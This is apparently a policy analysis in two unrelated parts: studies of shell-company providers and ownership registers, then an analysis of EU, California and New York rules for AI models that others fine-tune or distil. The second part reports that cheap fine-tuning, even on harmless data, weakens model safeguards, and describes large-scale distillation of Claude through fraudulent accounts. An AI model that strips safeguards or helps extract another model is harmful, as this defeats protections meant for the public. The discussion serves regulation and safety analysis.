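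Providers in tax havens followed the rules better than providers in the rich countries that had written them. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found that a customer had to approach more than 25 providers in offshore centres to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to tighten their laws while leaving many of their own providers unregulated. Some countries that did regulate providers had near-perfect records in the first experiment, so the rule can work where it is enforced.

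The researchers assigned the emails at random to test what changes a provider's behaviour. Some of the invented customers were ordinary consultants from countries such as Norway and Australia. Some worked in government procurement in countries with a reputation for corruption. Others worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and were citizens of countries that people associate with terrorism. Providers are supposed to examine risky customers more closely. The share offering a company without documents was almost the same for the corruption profile (8.9%) as for the ordinary one (8.7%), and was lower for the terrorism profile (5.4%). Both risky profiles got fewer replies, but also fewer demands for certified documents. One provider offered a customer with the terrorism profile an anonymous company for an extra $25.

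Telling providers about the rules or the penalties for breaking them did not make them more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality lowered the share of providers demanding certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. The share asking for no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, and more providers did not answer. The offer may have deterred some careful firms without persuading others to drop their checks, although the report treats the fall in demands for certified documents as a sign that money undermines the rules.

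*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) is a journal version of the study. The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches to providers. The share of approaches that led to an offer without documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. On these figures, an untraceable company was slightly easier to get than ten years earlier, despite the new laws passed in between.

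Findley and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the change. They had searched for providers more thoroughly the second time, and some firms had left the industry while others had entered it. Both rounds also measured only what providers offered by email, not what happened when a customer paid, so a firm that asked for no passport in its first reply could have asked for one later. Still, the comparison should have shown any improvement large enough to matter.

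The same paper compares the first round with a database of what the law required in each country. Countries with stricter laws had more compliant providers, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. Among the major centres, the United States fell furthest short of what its laws would predict. FATF's president said in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach".

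### What is in the registers, and what investigators have got out of them

The experiment tested the firms that sell companies and counted only demands for documents, so it could not detect any benefit from registers. There is less evidence on registers. Findley and colleagues found obviously false entries in the British register, including a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX. According to U4, the campaign group Global Witness compared the same register with other data in 2018 and found thousands of companies that had filed highly suspicious entries or had not complied at all.

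Studies that search ownership registers for oddities can easily spot absurd names, but they will miss most of the plausible false entries, such as the name of a cousin or an employee, which do more damage. Nobody knows what share of entries is wrong.

Even so, U4 collects examples of investigators using registers with some success. Britain's National Crime Agency, investigating a trafficker of glass eels worth an alleged £53 million, linked the recipient of a shipment to a company. The register showed that the trafficker owned 80% of the company, which helped to convict him. In another case, British authorities needed to identify the owner of a company that held expensive London property. They confirmed the owner through an arrangement that requires Britain's overseas territories to answer such questions within 24 hours. This supported the country's first unexplained wealth order, which requires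 a person to explain the source of their wealth. Denmark's financial intelligence unit has linked the company register to its database of suspicious transactions so that software can search for connected companies.

Journalists have used these registers too. In the OpenLux investigation, reporters copied Luxembourg's register, which was then public, and found that the owners included dozens of foreign citizens with links to corruption, organised crime or tax offences. Earlier investigations of this kind, such as the Panama Papers, had depended on leaks.

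Governments and campaigners chose to publish these success stories, which do not show how often a search fails. The eel trafficker had registered 80% of the company in his own name. Still, comparison with countries that had no register suggests that registers help. In 2016, before Canada had one, FATF's evaluators found that its police had all the legal powers they needed but had identified the beneficial owners of Canadian companies in very few cases. A register seems to help most with people who are careless, or who have to be truthful in one place to get something they want, such as clear title to a house.

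### The arguments over thresholds, cost and privacy

The Tax Justice Network wants to abolish the 25% threshold and record everyone who holds even one share or vote, as Argentina and Ecuador do. It argues that criminals deliberately keep their holdings below 25%, and that the change would cost nothing because a company must already identify every holder to know whether anyone's direct and indirect holdings add up to 25%.

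The first argument is strong, since anyone can read the threshold and arrange to hold 24%. The second is true in theory, but a company with no reason for suspicion is unlikely to trace the people behind a 1% stake. Under the new rule it would have to, and somebody would have to check the extra names. Critics say authorities already have more data than they can process. The group replies that software can search the data for patterns, which is plausible if the data is accurate. Abolishing the threshold would put the five nominees from the earlier example on the register, but the register would not show whose instructions they follow.

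Business groups object to the cost. According to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), FinCEN had estimated that the first round of reports would cost $21.7 billion in labour, or about $680 for each of 32 million companies. In later years, initial reports would cost $3.3 billion a year, plus the cost of updates. The Treasury defends the exemption by arguing that most of the companies are small businesses with honest owners, and that the reports would not be useful enough to justify the burden.

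Prosecutors dispute the second half of that. In *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement by the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, the head of the National District Attorneys Association says the exemption has significantly hindered investigations of shell companies that cartels and traffickers use. The coalition adds that foreign criminals commonly use American companies, which weakens the case for requiring only foreign companies to report their owners. It also warns that FATF might censure the United States, whose rating on Recommendation 24 improved in 2024 because of the Act.

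Honest owners bear nearly all the cost of an ownership register, which is unavoidable because the authorities do not know in advance who is dishonest. The American register offers little evidence on whether the benefit justifies that cost, since it covered domestic companies for less than fifteen months and courts suspended the deadlines for part of that time.

The European and American courts disagree less about privacy than they may appear to. The EU court objected to showing owners' details to everyone, and the American appeals court upheld collecting them for the authorities. A register open only to the authorities would satisfy both, but it would lose the benefits of public access. Journalists and campaigners find errors that officials miss, and U4 notes that foreign police have used public registers to avoid slow official requests. Some human rights groups worry instead that governments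 will use the data against opponents or minorities. The Tax Justice Network answers that rich people who hide their wealth are the greater danger to democracy, but dissidents could still be at risk when their own government keeps the register.

### Lessons on verification, thresholds and coverage

A company register has to verify that the person it names exists and that this person controls the company. Britain's identity checks address the first, but the second requires evidence from outside the company. EU rules require banks, lawyers and others who check customers to report any discrepancy between their findings and the register, and in Denmark lawyers or auditors often have to confirm an entry when a company is formed. Companies also need a reason to report accurately. Slovakia makes registration a condition of public contracts and can withdraw a contract from a company that breaks the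 rules, which gives an honest entry some commercial value.

An ownership percentage threshold is useful for routine cases because companies can apply it easily and officials can check the arithmetic. It should not be the only test, since people who want to hide can keep their stakes below the threshold. A law also needs to count a company's full stake as belonging to its majority owner, multiply percentages along the ownership chain, and cover anyone who gives the orders, whatever shares that person holds. Who gives the orders is the hardest of these to establish and the easiest to lie about, so that test depends most on verification.

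Coverage matters because owners choose where to form their companies. Pressure on the tax havens worked to some extent, but customers could still go to providers in Wyoming or Nevada. The American exemption has made that choice easier. A foreign owner would have to report a company formed in Panama and registered in the United States, but not one formed in Delaware. A bank that opens an account for the Delaware company must still ask who owns it.

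## Who owes the duties after a model is fine-tuned?

In the hypothetical supply chain, firm F fine-tuned developer D's model M with 1% of the computing power D used to train it. F almost certainly has no duties as a model developer in the EU, California or New York, regardless of how the fine-tuning changed M.

### The one-third rule

According to the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adapt an idea from EU product law, where a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These changes are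 hard to measure, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion" that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a ratio because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in a model multiplied by the number of examples it trains on. Training a model with n parameters on t examples takes about k × n × t, where k is a constant, and fine-tuning it on s examples takes about k × n × s. The ratio of fine-tuning compute to original compute is therefore about s/t, so a modifier crosses the one-third threshold roughly when it trains on more than a third as many examples as the developer did. A fixed number of FLOP would be harder on firms that modify large models, since the same data takes more compute on a larger model.

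D trained M with 3×10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. F used 3×10^24 FLOP and would have needed more than 33 times as much to cross it.

Few firms that fine-tune a model will become providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers do so only "in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines describe the criterion for becoming a provider as mainly forward-looking, because fine-tuning runs may grow.

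The 2025 text appears to be current. The European Commission dates the guidelines 18 July 2025 on its page and shows no later version. The law firm Mayer Brown dates them to 2026, but it gives two different dates, 28 April and 18 July, and describes the same 10^23 threshold. The Commission can review the guidelines whenever experience or technology requires. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office's answers to some common questions about the Act link a modifier's duties to how far it changed the model and how much operational control it has over the result.

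### When the original figure is secret

F can apply the rule only if it knows how much compute D used, and D may not have told it. The European Commission lists computing resources among the information a developer must document for the authorities, but not among what it must tell companies that build on its model. F might still estimate D's compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

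If F cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, such as M, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22.

The fallback threshold for M is one-thirtieth of the ordinary one, and F's compute is just below it. Had F used 4×10^24 FLOP, it would have had a provider's full duties if D had kept M's compute secret, and none if D had published the figure. The Commission may have meant this as a precaution for cases where nobody can check the ratio, but F would still take on those duties because D withheld the figure.

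### What a modifier above the line owes

Suppose F had used 1.2×10^26 FLOP, 40% of the original compute. It would then be the provider of its version and have the baseline duties of Article 53, but only for its own changes. Its documentation would cover the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover the data it added. This limit is sensible because F cannot describe training it never saw. If F were outside the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there.

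The safety duties are heavier. M poses systemic risk, so the Commission presumes that F's version does too. F would have to notify the Commission and carry out all the duties of Article 55. The guidelines do not expressly limit these duties to the modification, although the recital they quote says a modifier's obligations should be. The Commission argues that F should bear these duties because D could not reasonably foresee how so large a change would affect systemic risk.

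F may not be able to do this well. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may be unable to identify and reduce the risks of their changes if they know too little about the underlying model. If F sells a modified model but builds no system with it, Article 53 gives F no right to information from D, so F would have to negotiate for that information.

### Fine-tuning through an API

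So far F has held M's weights. F could instead send its training examples to D through an API. D would then train the model on its own computers and keep the resulting weights. A footnote in the guidelines says the authorities must decide case by case whether the original provider or the downstream company made such a modification, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

If that makes D the modifier, F's version is another version of D's own model, and D's duties should extend to it. This would close much of the gap for commercial fine-tuning. D could test the version before running it for F and switch it off if something went wrong. But F chose the data and knows what the version is for, and D may have thousands of customers like F. The footnote doesn't settle how much D would have to check.

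Under the guidelines, anyone acting on the original provider's behalf is also not a downstream modifier, which could matter if F were D's subsidiary.

### Who answers for a smaller change?

When a company modifies a model, the duties could rest with the original provider, the modifier or both. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says the answer is not always clear. The EU guidelines explain when a modifier takes on duties, but they do not say who is responsible for the effects of a change too small to trigger those duties. After such a change, the original provider is still the model's only provider.

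The Commission's reasoning supports the same conclusion. If D need not answer for large modifications because it cannot foresee their effects, it presumably should foresee the effects of small ones. Article 55 requires D to assess the systemic risks of M, so before release D should consider what M could do if cheaply fine-tuned, and it can test this by fine-tuning copies itself. But D cannot test the version F made, and if F holds the weights, D cannot repair or withdraw that version either.

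A regulator could try to hold F responsible instead. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the change to the model is significant, and compute is a sign of that. If F removed M's safeguards, it arguably changed M's systemic risk significantly, even if it used only 1% of the compute. F would point to the FAQ, which says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the compute. It could add that the guidelines expressly allow exceptions to the 10^23 test for general-purpose models but mention none for the one-third rule. Courts are not bound by either the guidelines or the FAQ.

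The regulator would also have to notice F. According to CADE, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those are not enough. That approach works better with a few well-known developers than with thousands of fine-tuners.

### Three modifiers in a row

The one-third rule applies to each modification separately. Suppose X fine-tunes M with 9×10^25 FLOP, Y fine-tunes X's version with the same amount, and Z then does the same with Y's version. The table compares the compute each of them used with the training compute of the model they received.

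| Firm | Compute behind the model it received | A third of that | Compute it used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0×10^26 | 1.0×10^26 | 0.9×10^26 | 30% |
| Y | 3.9×10^26 | 1.3×10^26 | 0.9×10^26 | 23% |
| Z | 4.8×10^26 | 1.6×10^26 | 0.9×10^26 | 19% |

None of them crosses the threshold, although together they used 2.7×10^26 FLOP, 90% of what D used. A single firm that did all this work in one run would have far exceeded it. The guidelines do not define "the original model" for a series of modifications. If it always means M, the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, and all three firms are still below it. If it means the model each firm received, the threshold rises with every modification.

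Anti-money-laundering law has faced this problem with ownership stakes, and its better versions add up what one person holds through several companies. The guidelines have no similar rule for adding up modifications. If Y could neither learn nor estimate how much compute went into X's version, the fallback would lower Y's threshold to 3.3×10^24 FLOP and make Y a provider. Y would then have a provider's duties only because the records were poor.

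There is a related gap near the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes at 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2×10^24. The guidelines count the compute behind any weights that a developer starts from, so the modified model has a total of 1.1×10^25 and is over the threshold. The modifier used only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the original developer never made a model above the threshold. Read literally, the guidelines leave nobody clearly responsible for the safety of a model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, unless the Commission intervenes.

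Few companies can afford 9×10^25 FLOP, so the example of X, Y and Z is for now mostly a way to test the rule's logic. The second gap can arise with much less compute and is more likely to occur.

### How California and New York count fine-tuning

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does the same. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A developer that trained a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and later fine-tuned it with 2×10^25 would reach a total of 1.1×10^26 and be a frontier developer.

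On the more natural reading, a small fine-tuner like F is not a frontier developer. Training F's version of M took 3.03×10^26 FLOP in total, but D used nearly all of it. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and F used only 3×10^24 FLOP. X, Y and Z are not frontier developers on this reading either, because each used less than 10^26. D does not have to publish a new transparency report for F's version, since D did not release it.

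The two approaches give the same threshold for M only because of the figures in the example. The EU's threshold varies with the size of the original model, while the states' threshold is fixed.

| Compute used for the original model | EU line for a modifier | California and New York line for a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 3×10^26 FLOP (M) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3×10^27 FLOP | 10^27 | 10^26 |

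As models grow, the state rules will therefore cover some modifiers that the EU rule misses. The states also add up the compute a company uses across successive changes to a model, so a company that fine-tuned M twice with 9×10^25 FLOP each time would exceed their threshold. Neither approach covers a company that makes a small but harmful change.

### Small changes can weaken safeguards

Experiments show that the danger fine-tuning adds is not simply proportional to the amount of training, which weakens the case for using compute as the test. The experiment with harmless datasets that Williams and colleagues cite comes from a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers.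 They gave each model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had another model judge the answers.

After fine-tuning on one of these harmless datasets, the share of requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from about 6% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2. The fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the models' original training compute, and nothing in the data was meant to remove safeguards.

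Both models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The tests also provide little evidence about products that have separate filters around the model. Even so, a firm that damages safeguards by accident may not find out unless it repeats the safety tests. Williams and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers removed safeguards deliberately and cheaply, or found that a model's capabilities can improve significantly without expensive retraining.

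The one-third rule is therefore better at identifying modifiers who have a lot to document than at identifying those who have made a model less safe. A company that trains on a third as much data as the original developer has plenty to put in a training summary. F, with its 1%, has little to put in one, but it could still have made M much more dangerous.

### Regulate the modifier, the developer or neither?

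Williams and colleagues set out three options. One is that a government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and to report risks and incidents. This puts the duty on the company that made the change, but the rules would cover a large and varied group across the world, from individuals to big corporations.

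It could instead make upstream developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. D might have to build in certain safeguards and limit what customers can change. A regulator would then deal with a few well-funded companies. But D cannot predict every modification, and if its measures failed, the regulator might have no power to act against F. D might also protect itself by forbidding useful changes.

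The remaining option is to pass no new rules for modifiers and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue for harm. This option costs small firms the least but may do too little about the risks.

The paper combines the three. It recommends voluntary guidance for both groups and says that rules for upstream developers should include some requirements on modification. Duties for downstream developers would follow only where they "retain the ability to increase risk to unacceptable levels". That means the modifier must still be able to raise the risk despite the measures taken upstream, and the resulting risk must be unacceptable.

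The condition would treat F differently depending on how F got M. If F works through D's API, D can restrict and inspect the fine-tuning, so F may have little ability left to raise the risk. If F holds the weights, D can restrict F only through licence terms, which F could break. Whether the risk is then unacceptable depends on what M can do. Removing the safeguards may do little harm if M is weak, but a great deal if M could help someone make a biological weapon. Duties for modifiers therefore make most sense for very capable models whose weights others can obtain. The condition would be harder to apply than a compute threshold, because someone would have to judge what counts as unacceptable.

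### Judging a change by its effects

The AI Act already has a test based on effects, but it covers AI systems rather than models. From December 2027, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, as P would if it built a recruitment tool on F's version of M. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

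CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, proposes ways to make this test more predictable. The Commission's guidance could base the test on whether a change creates new functions that bring new or greater risks, or significantly affects the system's performance, including bias and robustness. It could distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight. It could also list examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software does. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible.

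The paper's examples show why compute would be a poor test here. In one, a retailer changes how its recruitment software weights different scores and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. This involves no training, but it may change the risk to applicants. In another, a hospital uses four AI systems that feed into one another. The supplier of the first recalibrates it, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients, but two of the other systems now receive risk scores unlike those their makers tested them on. No single change is substantial, but the combined system may be riskier. X, Y and Z raise a similar problem with models, and the paper leaves open how to divide responsibility in such cases.

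CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, and says they bear no responsibility for the content. All three have an interest in clear and narrow rules. Still, criteria based on effects would probably cover some small changes that fall below a compute threshold.

The proposals would need adapting before they could apply to F. A regulator can compare a high-risk system before and after a change because the system has an initial assessment. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have none. For M, D's own test results could serve as the baseline if F could see them.

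In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, published in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, Teichmann (2026) proposes allocating duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Those who design and train a model would have transparency and safety duties, and those who adapt or use it in a particular setting would manage and oversee the risks there.

These principles conflict when applied to F. If F holds the weights, it controls its version, can best foresee the effects of its own data, and earns money from the result. D, however, is probably far better able to test for serious dangers. A reasonable division would have F check what it changed and D supply the knowledge and perhaps the tests.

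### The objection about small firms

Any duty on F would also fall on many smaller companies, and on individuals who fine-tune models as a hobby. Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately and discourage innovation. A start-up with five employees cannot produce the kind of risk assessment that a large laboratory can. If the law required it to, the start-up might give up fine-tuning or buy a finished version from D, which would strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

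But lawmakers can target these duties more carefully. Williams and colleagues suggest criteria that would limit them to the modifiers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Most people who fine-tune a small model to sort invoices would have no new duties. The duties can also be modest. In the 2023 experiment, asking the model the same safety questions before and after fine-tuning was enough to reveal the damage, and that is far cheaper than a full risk assessment.

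Exempting firms by size alone would be a mistake, because removing safeguards is cheap and a small firm can put a dangerous model online as easily as a large one. A better exemption would depend on what the original model can do and whether the modifier has its weights.

The harder part of the objection is that a small firm may lack expertise. It can repeat a set of questions, but it may not know which questions matter or which answers are worrying. D could supply a standard test with the model, at least for common kinds of misuse. For the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons, D may have good reason to keep the test secret, and F would then need D or a public body to run it.

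## Who owes the duties for a model distilled from another?

Firm S sent M a great many questions and trained a student model on the answers, without using M's weights. The training took 6×10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of what developer D used for M. F's fine-tuned version still contained M's weights in altered form, so a regulator could at least ask what had changed. Distillation leaves M unchanged and produces a new model with its own weights, so rules about changes to a model fit it badly. Compute-based rules count only the student's much smaller figure.

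### Whose model is the student?

Developers often distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. Suppose developer D distils its model M into a smaller model, M-Mini. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats whatever a provider develops after a model's main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and gives distillation as an example. M-Mini therefore counts as M, and D must assess and reduce M-Mini's systemic risks even if M-Mini alone took far less than 10^25 FLOP. The same applies if D pays another firm to do the distilling.

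If D licenses S to distil M for S's own product, S is not acting for D, so the student is a separate model and S is its provider. D could make safety tests a condition of the licence, but the guidelines do not require it to.

An unauthorised distiller (S) is also the provider of its student model, because provider status under the guidelines does not depend on whether the teacher's owner (D) agreed. The practical difference is that D may not know the student exists, and S has a reason to hide the student's origin. With or without a licence, S has no right to D's documentation under Article 53, and neither does a fine-tuner that builds no AI system.

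S would have a weak argument that it merely modified M, because M has not changed. If the argument succeeded, the one-third rule would apply, and S's 2% would free it from every duty of a model developer. S would have a stronger claim to be a modifier if it took an open-weight model and trained it further on M's answers, as many distillers do. It would then be a modifier of the open model. If that model took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, a third of it is about 6.7×10^24, and S's 6×10^24 falls just short. S would have no duties as a model developer, although its model would have taken 2.6×10^25 FLOP in total and been trained on M's answers.

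### Which compute counts

The rest of this section assumes that S trained its student from scratch. Under an annex to the guidelines, the computation S must count depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, S counts only the computation that updates the student's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts nearly all the computation that contributed to the student's capabilities, including the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model).

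The compute used to generate synthetic data counts only if the data is not publicly accessible, since nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public text. S must also count the compute for samples it discarded, so if it generated 100 and kept the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100.

The annex does not specify whether this covers answers that someone else's computers produced. M's answers to S are non-public synthetic data, so a literal reading includes them. But D's computers produced them, and S may not know how large M is. The guidelines accept estimates, so S could make one.

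A rough calculation suggests that the answer will seldom matter. Under the guidelines, training a typical large language model takes about 6 × P × T FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Generating T tokens takes about a third as much, or 2 × P × T. If M has a trillion parameters and S collected 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, generating those 32 billion tokens took 2 × 10^12 × 3.2×10^10 = 6.4×10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the compute S used for training. S would need roughly a billion such answers to bring its total to 10^25 FLOP.

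The annex expressly excludes the compute that D used to train M, which would make a difference. If S had to include it, the student's total would be 3.06×10^26 FLOP, above every threshold in the European and American laws. The annex gives no reason for the exclusion, but one good reason is that a hobbyist who trained a tiny model on a few hundred of M's answers would otherwise have to count all of M's training compute.

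### What S owes

| Test | What S counts | S's total | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Updates to the student's parameters | 6×10^24 | 10^23 | Baseline duties of Article 53 |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | The same, plus non-public synthetic data | Slightly over 6×10^24 | 10^25 | No presumption |
| California and New York: frontier model | Training and later modifications | 6×10^24 | 10^26 | No duties |

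In the EU, S therefore has all four duties of Article 53, or only the two covering the copyright policy and the training summary if it releases the student model as open source. F, who fine-tuned M, has no duties.

If S distilled M without authorisation, an honest summary of its training content would mention M's answers and so give D evidence that S had breached D's terms. S therefore has an incentive to describe its data vaguely, and a regulator would need another way to establish which model the student was distilled from, which a later section discusses.

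S has no safety duties unless the student counts as posing systemic risk for some reason other than compute. A model qualifies, whatever its compute, if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and its provider has the duties of Article 55 from that moment. But the duty to notify the Commission currently depends on compute alone, so S could have full safety duties for a student as capable as any model in the world without having to notify the Commission about it.

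The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties then start when the Commission informs S of the decision. Both routes require someone to notice the student model and test it.

The American state laws are narrower still. M-Mini counts as part of M in the EU, but in California and New York it is probably not a frontier model if its own training took less than 10^26 FLOP. D would then owe no transparency report for it, unless a regulator considered it a substantially modified version of M. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would also start its duties at 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so S would be outside that too.

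### The clause New York removed

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models. The first RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model in two ways (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). One definition required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The other covered any model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill as introduced in the State Senate did not include the $5 million minimum.

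S's student would probably have qualified as a frontier model. The bill's two thresholds for a teacher imply a price of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, so S's training run would have cost about $6 million. But the bill imposed duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. S would have had to train about 17 such students before the duties applied to it.

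The definition of distillation also had gaps. It covered supervised learning, in which the student imitates examples, so it might have missed a student that learned by having the teacher grade its attempts. It also required the teacher to meet the first definition, which left out a model distilled from a student.

The clause would have mattered more for the largest developers. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* notes that these developers use distillation to make cheaper versions of their main models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. D had already spent enough to qualify as a large developer, so it would have had to prepare a safety protocol for M-Mini too.

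The March 2026 amendment deleted the clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed both the dollar threshold and the part on distillation, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) concludes that the law no longer covers distilled models. In early January, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still expected the clause to survive alongside the new $500 million revenue test. That combination would have covered a large company such as Alibaba but left out most start-ups.

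The published reasons concern the bill as a whole. According to DWT, Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also wanted a common standard with California, whose law has no distillation clause. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies had asked for the same thing, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes concern that developers would face different rules in different states.

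Lapowsky (2025), in an article for the news site Transformer, reports that the clause was meant to ensure that the law reached companies like China's DeepSeek. It would have reached a Chinese distiller only if the company had spent more than $100 million on frontier models and its model was in use in New York, and the state would still have had to enforce the law against a company in China. An anonymous source who had seen the governor's changes therefore overstated the loss in saying, "They just let China off the hook." But New York did give up the principle that the duties attached to a model can depend on the model it was distilled from.

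### How much distillation is going on?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying the abilities of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly through the resale networks covered in the next section. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and more than 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

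The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, a kind of training that New York's definition might have missed. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

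Anthropic can count the requests to its own service, so its figures for accounts and exchanges are probably sound. It has less evidence for its claim that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, because it cannot observe how they used the answers. It also competes with the laboratories and supports export controls on chips, which it believes distillation undermines. Its post includes no replies from the three companies.

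In September, a joint advisory on distillation from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development.

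Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1, and not in the period the advisory gives.

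The amount of distilled data is also a poor guide to how much a student model gained from its teacher. With S's compute, a model of 100 billion parameters would train on about 10 trillion tokens. All 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report, at 2,000 tokens each, would make up 0.3% of that. But developers tend to use such data late in training, when a small amount of good data can greatly change a model's behaviour. Determining whether distillation was central to the companies' work or a useful extra would require their training records, or experiments with and without the distilled data.

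The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. New York's first law would have left that out too, since it counted only the compute for the final training run. On the published figure, DeepSeek's model would have just passed the $5 million minimum, and the company would have been far below the $100 million threshold for a large developer.

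### Do safeguards pass from teacher to student?

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards, but its post describes no test of this. There are two good reasons to expect it. First, some of the teacher's safeguards may be separate filters that check requests and answers, and the student cannot copy a filter by training on the answers that got through. Second, the teacher's own refusals appear only when someone makes a dangerous request, so a distiller who asks only about programming will collect very few refusals for the student to imitate.

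The 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues offers indirect evidence. One of the harmless datasets that weakened their models' safeguards was Alpaca. Stanford researchers had generated its answers with an OpenAI model, so fine-tuning on it was a simple form of distillation. The student models did not gain enough caution from the teacher model's answers to offset what they lost. But the students already had safeguards before fine-tuning, and the teacher was less cautious than current models. The result is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a new student would behave, though it is still a reason to test distilled models.

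By the same reasoning, the danger is somewhat limited, because S cannot collect an explanation of how to make a weapon from M if M refuses to give one. The student might still reason well enough to work it out, or know it from other training data, and it would not have been trained to refuse to share it. Someone would have to test the student to find out. D cannot test a model it does not know about, and the law will normally not require S to test the student if it falls below 10^25 FLOP.

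### Bills against unauthorised distillation

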